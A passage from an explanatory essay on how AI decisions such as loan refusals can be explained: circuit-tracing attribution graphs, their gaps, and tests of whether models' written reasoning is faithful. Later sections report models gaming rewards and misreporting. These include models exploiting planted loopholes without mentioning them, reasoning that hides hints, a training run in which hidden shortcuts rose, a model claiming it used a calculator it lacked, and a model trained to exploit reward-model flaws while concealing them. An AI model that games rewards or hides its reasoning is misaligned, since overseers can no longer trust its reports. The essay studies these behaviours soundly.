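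Good documentation makes up for part of this. OLMo's documentation lists the data for each training stage, and most of the pretraining documents include the original web page's address. For the knee X-rays, a column recording the hospital and scanner would let an engineer count how often each one coincides with disease before training a model. A similar count exposed the word "Posting" in the newsgroup data. Documentation gives auditors a list of patterns to suspect, but it can't show that a model learned them.

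Even a perfect trace to the training data doesn't show how the model processes a new input. The applicant at the averaging bank could learn that the refusal goes back to one loan that lost 1,000 dollars. They still wouldn't know whether the bank had grouped them with that borrower because of their income or their debts, or how much either would have to change for the bank to approve them.

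## Inspecting the network and asking the model

The applicant at the averaging bank could find out which past loan led to the refusal, but not which details had made the bank treat the two borrowers as similar. With a neural network, researchers can look for such details in the network's internal activity while it handles the application. If the network is a language model, anyone can also ask it which details mattered.

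### Splitting the activity into parts

A typical neuron in a language model responds to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. One likely reason is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. In the AI company Anthropic's paper *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues therefore train a second network to imitate the first with parts that are easier to interpret. These parts are internal features, unlike input features such as income.

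A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information from one word to another, and blocks of neurons, which process the information at each word. The second network replaces only the blocks of neurons. Each internal feature reads the activity at one layer, switches on if its total input is above a threshold, and adds something to the output of that block and all later ones. Training makes this sum small:

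$$\sum_{\ell}\big\|\hat y^{\ell}-y^{\ell}\big\|^2+\lambda\sum_{\ell,i}\tanh\!\big(c\,\|W_i^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

Here $y^{\ell}$ is the output of the original block at layer $\ell$ and $\hat y^{\ell}$ is the imitation. The activity of internal feature $i$ is $a_i^{\ell}$, and $\|W_i^{\ell}\|$ is the strength of its outgoing connections. The first term penalises inaccuracy. The second penalises activity, and because tanh levels off, it roughly counts the active internal features. The constants $\lambda$ and $c$ set how much that count matters. The largest imitation built for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, has 30 million internal features, with an average of 235 active per token.

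Researchers label an internal feature by reading passages in which it is active and looking at which words it makes more likely. If the passages are mostly about Texas, the researchers call the feature "Texas".

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used these internal features to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answers "Austin". It might first work out that Dallas is in Texas, or it might simply have memorised the answer. The researchers investigated this as follows:

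1. Run the model on the sentence and record which internal features are active.
2. Wherever the imitation differs from the original model, add an error term that makes up the difference.
3. Hold the attention fixed and calculate how strongly each internal feature pushes each later one, and how strongly it pushes the answer.
4. Discard everything that contributes little to the answer.
5. Group internal features that have similar meanings and roles.
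6. Change the activity of each group in the original model and see what happens.

Steps 1 to 5 produce an attribution graph, a diagram of the internal features (the nodes) and the links between them. The link from internal feature $s$ to internal feature $t$ has strength

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of $s$ on this input and $w_{s\to t}$ is a connection weight. The links into $t$ add up to its total input. This is the same arithmetic as in the loan formula, where each term is a coefficient times a value. A link is therefore an attribution whose reference is "$s$ switched off".

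In the Dallas graph, internal features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a group that makes the model more likely to name a capital. The Texas features and this group both activate another group that promotes the word "Austin".

The last step is necessary because links have the same weakness as the scores for the two fraud checks. Suppose both warning flags are on and each sends 1 to an internal feature for holding the payment, so the feature's total input is 2. If the feature's threshold is 0.5, either flag would have been enough, but if it is 1.5, both were necessary. Both links are 1 in either case. Reading the threshold would be enough to tell which is true in this small example, but in a graph with hundreds of nodes it's easier to switch something off.

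When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas group, the Texas group became less active, the "name a capital" group hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "name a capital" group, the model completed the sentence with words that weren't capitals. They then left "Dallas" in the sentence but replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, taken from a similar sentence about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

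This last result is more informative than any change to the input. Writing "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" would also produce "Sacramento", but so would a model that had memorised a capital for every city. If the model had only memorised the link from Dallas to Austin, replacing Texas would have had no effect. (The graph also contains direct links from Dallas to Austin, so some memorisation probably operates alongside the two steps.)

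An attribution over the input could only have divided the credit among words such as "capital" and "Dallas", because Texas isn't in the sentence. The same limit matters more in a medical example from the same paper. The prompt described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, abdominal pain, a headache and abnormal liver tests. When asked which other symptom to check for, the model suggested visual disturbances. Internal features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the word didn't appear in the text, and their strongest inputs were the pregnancy and then the blood pressure. Suppressing these features changed the model's most likely suggestion to decreased appetite, a symptom of the gallbladder problems it had also represented. A doctor can judge an explanation that names preeclampsia much more easily than a score for each word.

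Interventions could also help show whether a disease model uses race or, as Glocker and colleagues warned, merely contains information about it. Researchers could suppress the internal features that represent race and check whether diagnoses change. This would work only if they had found all of those features and suppressing them disturbed nothing else.

### How much a graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues found that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes. The figure is a rough impression rather than a measured rate, and nobody knows whether the method would work better or worse on loan applications. If the rate were the same, a lender would lack a usable explanation for about three in four refusals.

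Measurements of the imitation network give some idea why. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the blocks of neurons in an 18-layer test model with internal features, the most likely next token stayed the same in 50% of cases. This test is fairly demanding because it excludes tokens that the original model predicted with high confidence. The average error in reproducing the blocks' output was about 11.5% for the test model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

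In the graph of a single input, the error terms fill these gaps exactly. This guarantees that the output matches the original model's, so the match is not evidence that the graph is right. Nothing in the graph leads into an error term, so a researcher who traces the answer back to one can go no further. In one example, someone scrambled the letters of a request for a program that searches for passwords. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show how the model had recognised a request it should refuse.

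Making a graph readable removes still more. Ameisen and colleagues simplified the graph for one acronym to different degrees and measured how much of the input to its important nodes was still accounted for:

| Nodes kept | Share accounted for |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The 55-node version uses the researchers' default setting. The published diagrams show even less, because each includes only a few groups that someone chose as the interesting part. This is the same trade-off between length and accuracy, here with numbers from a real model.

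Holding the attention fixed hides why the model drew on one word rather than another. For example, the model correctly answers B when asked what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A to C. The graph traces this answer to an internal feature that is active on the correct option, but does not show what identified 1945 as correct. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) responds directly to the objection by extending the method to explain attention through pairs of internal features and adding the results to the graphs. But the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of internal features, so there is more to search and read.

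The graphs also show only internal features that are active. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default, and features for familiar names switch them off. When the model invents an answer, part of the explanation is that the "can't answer" features were off, and a standard graph leaves them out. Researchers can add inactive features by hand, but only if they already suspect that they matter.

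An accurate imitation might still work differently from the original. To check, Ameisen and colleagues disturbed both networks in the same way. One layer later the effects were similar in direction (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over the following layers. Short links in a graph are therefore more reliable than long chains. The case studies provide a coarser test, since they change whole groups of features at once and usually report the layers where the effect was largest. Some of the agreement is automatic, because the procedure guarantees that nearby internal features respond as the graph predicts. Changes in the model's output, such as the switch to "Sacramento", are the most convincing evidence.

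### Several accounts of one network

More than one graph may pass these tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) finds that the usual criteria don't single out one account of a network, using a setting simple enough to list all the candidates. Several circuits (parts of the network) reproduced the behaviour without error, and each had several valid interpretations. Several algorithms also matched the network perfectly when researchers copied internal activity from one input to another, and a single algorithm could match in several places in the network.

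For example, suppose a network for the either-flag check has two hidden units, each of which switches on when at least one flag is on, and the network holds the payment if either unit is on. Each unit is then a circuit that reproduces every decision by itself. This kind of ambiguity is fairly harmless, because a fuller account can include both units and add that either is enough.

Interpreting a single unit can be harder, because what it computes depends on what its values stand for. For example, a unit's activity might be high only when both of its inputs are high. If "high" stands for "true", the unit computes "and". If "low" stands for "true", it computes "or", since its activity is low whenever at least one input is low. Researchers know what the values stand for at the network's inputs and outputs, but deep inside a large network they have to infer it.

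The result about algorithms is the most troubling, because researchers normally use interventions to choose between accounts, and here incompatible accounts passed those tests. One reply is that no single test should decide between accounts, and *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* points to a framework by Vilas and colleagues that requires several complementary criteria. It's also unclear how the result carries over to large models, which offer more ways to test an account but also allow more alternatives. And for many purposes it may not matter which account is right. If two accounts predict the same effect from suppressing the internal features for postcode, a bank that wants to know about postcodes can use either.

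Here, a single fixed model has several explanations. This is a separate problem from instability across retrained models. In the Rashomon examples, the lender has many models, each with definite attributions. A lender that retrains its network could face both problems.

Researchers also choose what form the account takes. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, describes circuits as an approach of growing interest, but not as the only way to model a mechanism. In the 1990s, Giles and colleagues took a network that reads one word at a time and sorted its internal states into a limited number of types. They then described each decision as a series of moves between types, much as one might describe a traffic light.

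### Do internal features beat simpler methods?

If internal features are the parts a model works with, they should be useful for practical tasks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this on 113 classification datasets, using sparse autoencoders, a related way of finding internal features. They compared classifiers trained on these features with classifiers trained on the model's raw activity, including when data was scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled. The features sometimes gave better results on a particular dataset, but adding them to the available methods gave no consistent improvement. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that sparse autoencoders were worse than simple methods at detecting concepts and worse than ordinary written instructions at changing a model's behaviour.

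Ameisen and colleagues made a more favourable comparison, in which their internal features did better than individual neurons on every measure, including how well a language model could interpret them. But individual neurons are a weak baseline. They are so hard to interpret that researchers began looking for internal features instead.

The simple methods require someone to name the concept and supply labelled examples. An auditor who already suspects that the model relies on a hospital's mark can do that, and should probably use the simple method. Internal features are more useful to an auditor with no specific suspicion, because they come from the model's activity rather than a list of named concepts. Someone still has to recognise what each feature represents, and some may match no human concept.

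Labelling a network's internal features is error-prone even when the concept is simple. For two-digit addition, Ameisen and colleagues could plot how each feature responded to all 10,000 possible additions. The plots showed that several labels they had based on examples of text were wrong. They had labelled one feature as representing any sum ending in 5, when it represented a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. No such complete plot exists for concepts like creditworthiness.

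The internal features can also be too narrow. Twelve sentences that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during" shared no active internal feature, and larger imitation networks split concepts more finely. Researchers therefore group the features by hand.

Internal inspection in 2026 is a working research method, but a refused applicant cannot order it as a service. With the tools described in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), anyone can generate attribution graphs for popular models with public parameters. Researchers have also become better at finding the components behind a known behaviour, as the benchmark results of Arora and colleagues showed, but neither improvement helps a customer whose bank keeps its network secret.

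### Faithful self-explanations and the hint test

Asking the model requires no access to its internals. A self-explanation is a model's own account of how it reached an output, and it is faithful if it accurately describes what the model computed. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text becomes part of the model's input as it continues, so the answer may depend on it. But the text can omit factors that influence the answer and include reasoning that the model doesn't use.

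The standard way to test for omissions is to add a known influence:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often the written reasoning mentions the hint.

Some switches happen by chance. Suppose a bank uses a language model to sort applications into risk grades A to D. It takes 300 applications that the model didn't grade C and adds a note to each saying that an earlier reviewer chose C. With the note, 60 applications switch to C and 20 switch to one of the two remaining grades. That is 10 for each remaining grade, so about 10 of the 60 would probably have switched to C without the note. If the model's reasoning mentions the note in 15 cases, the rate of mention is 15 out of 50, or 30%, rather than 15 out of 60.

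Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran this kind of test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Their hints included a professor's supposed opinion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning 25% of the time on average, and in DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. For hints that presented the answer as the result of unauthorised access to a system, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it.

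Rewarding a model only for correct answers raised the rate at first, but it then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. The same paper describes training models in environments with a planted loophole that gave full marks for wrong answers. The models learned to use the loophole in over 99% of cases, but in five of the six environments they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

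The test detects only one omission, so these rates don't mean that most of what the models wrote was false. The rates also come from questions that a model can answer without writing much down. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that omissions are harder when the task is too difficult to do without written steps. That seems right, so written reasoning is probably better evidence about a long calculation than about a quick judgement. A decision on a simple loan application may be closer to a quick judgement.

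The test has the same weakness as the experiments with planted signals, because it covers only influences that the tester thought to add. A model's explanations might always mention a reviewer's note but never mention a postcode that affected the decision.

### When training changes the written reasoning

Trying to correct unfaithful reasoning by grading the reasoning itself can go wrong, as an analysis in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) shows. Google used a small training run, which wasn't part of any production model, to estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning. Google looked at shortcuts, which are ways to get a high score without doing the task properly, such as making a program pass its tests without fixing the fault.

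Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. During training, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. The model would have been cheating more and hiding a larger share of it, but anyone judging it by its vocabulary would have concluded that it was cheating much less.

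In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the grading process, mentions stayed roughly constant. This suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning, rather than training in general, caused the change. But this was a single small run, and the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere.

The result is a problem for anyone who wants models to give acceptable reasons. A bank that penalised its model for mentioning postcodes might get a model that still used them without mentioning them, and this would look the same as one that had stopped using them. Cheng also reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, can control its written reasoning better than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the relevant benchmark didn't exist yet. This ability doesn't prove that a model hides anything, but it means that a factor's absence from the written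 reasoning is weaker evidence that the model didn't use it.

### Where the internal evidence contradicts the model

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

The attribution graph instead shows two routes, with no sign of a carried 1. One route estimates the sum at about 92. The other handles only the last digits, using a memorised fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers suppressed the internal features for "ends in 6", only the last digit changed, giving 98. Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, which is harder to explain, so the account isn't perfect.

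The model's description isn't necessarily a lie. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to add and learns to explain addition in different ways. Its explanations imitate those in its training text, where people described their own methods. A model explaining a loan decision could easily do the same, because the training text contains plenty of standard reasons for refusing credit.

No test on inputs and outputs could have exposed the error here, because both methods give the same sums. The internal evidence shows how the model computes its output, which is what input-based methods are worst at explaining.

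The researchers also compared three pieces of written reasoning. For the square root of 0.64, the graph showed the model taking the square root of 64, as it had written. For the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had no access to one. The graph contained no sign of a real calculation, but these graphs have gaps, so this doesn't rule one out. The third problem required multiplying the cosine by 5, and the user claimed to have worked out a final answer of 4. The graph showed the model dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, then presenting 0.8 as the cosine.

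A test that didn't use the graph gave a consistent result. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model's reasoning about the cosine led to the new suggestion each time, while its reasoning about the square root always led to the correct result. This test was enough to show that the suggestion mattered, and the graph showed how the model had used it. The graph didn't show why the model attended to the suggestion at all. Lindsey and colleagues also had a good idea in advance of what they would find, which an auditor usually doesn't.

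Internal evidence is most valuable when a model has learned not to mention something. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in a reward model, the program that scores answers during training. For example, the reward model preferred poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Training had also penalised the model for mentioning these flaws. An internal feature for the flaws was active in all 100 test conversations, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the conversation format. Suppressing this feature and several related ones cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. Asking the model would have been of little use, but here too the researchers knew there was something to find.

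### When models report their internal states correctly

Self-explanations are not always imitation. To show that a report depends on a model's internal state, researchers have to change that state without changing the text the model reads. Jack Lindsey did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded the activity associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation. He then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought and what the thought was about.

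At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials, and it almost never reported an injected thought when there was none. The conversation contained no clue to the concept, so the correct reports must have depended on the internal change. But the model failed in about 80% of trials even at those settings, which matters just as much to anyone hoping to rely on such reports, and the injected activity is unlike anything that happens in normal use.

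*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Morris and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the applicant's question. The researchers trained GPT-4o and a smaller version to choose between options such as loans or holidays, using randomly chosen weights for the attributes of each option. The training examples showed only the choices, not the weights. When asked afterwards how much each attribute counted, the models gave answers that clearly tracked the weights they had learned. Training the models on correct reports made their answers more accurate, including about decisions that this training did not cover.

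This is encouraging because the weights were random, so the model could not have reported them accurately by repeating what people usually care about. But the task was also favourable to self-explanation, since it involved only a few named attributes combined in a simple weighted sum. Nobody has shown that a model can report equally well on the influence of a blurred background or a combination of a hundred weak signals. Where the influence does have a name, a self-explanation eases two difficulties with attributions by giving the applicant a sentence instead of a list of scores and the auditor a specific suspicion to test.

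The way to test a model's explanation of its decision depends on what the explanation says happened. Suppose a bank's language model refuses a loan applicant and writes that the debt ratio was too high. The bank can check this by running the model again with a lower debt ratio, several times if its answers vary. If the model instead writes that it first estimated the applicant's spare income and then compared it with the repayments, rerunning the model can't confirm the order of those steps. Someone has to look for the estimate inside the network, change it and see whether the decision changes accordingly.
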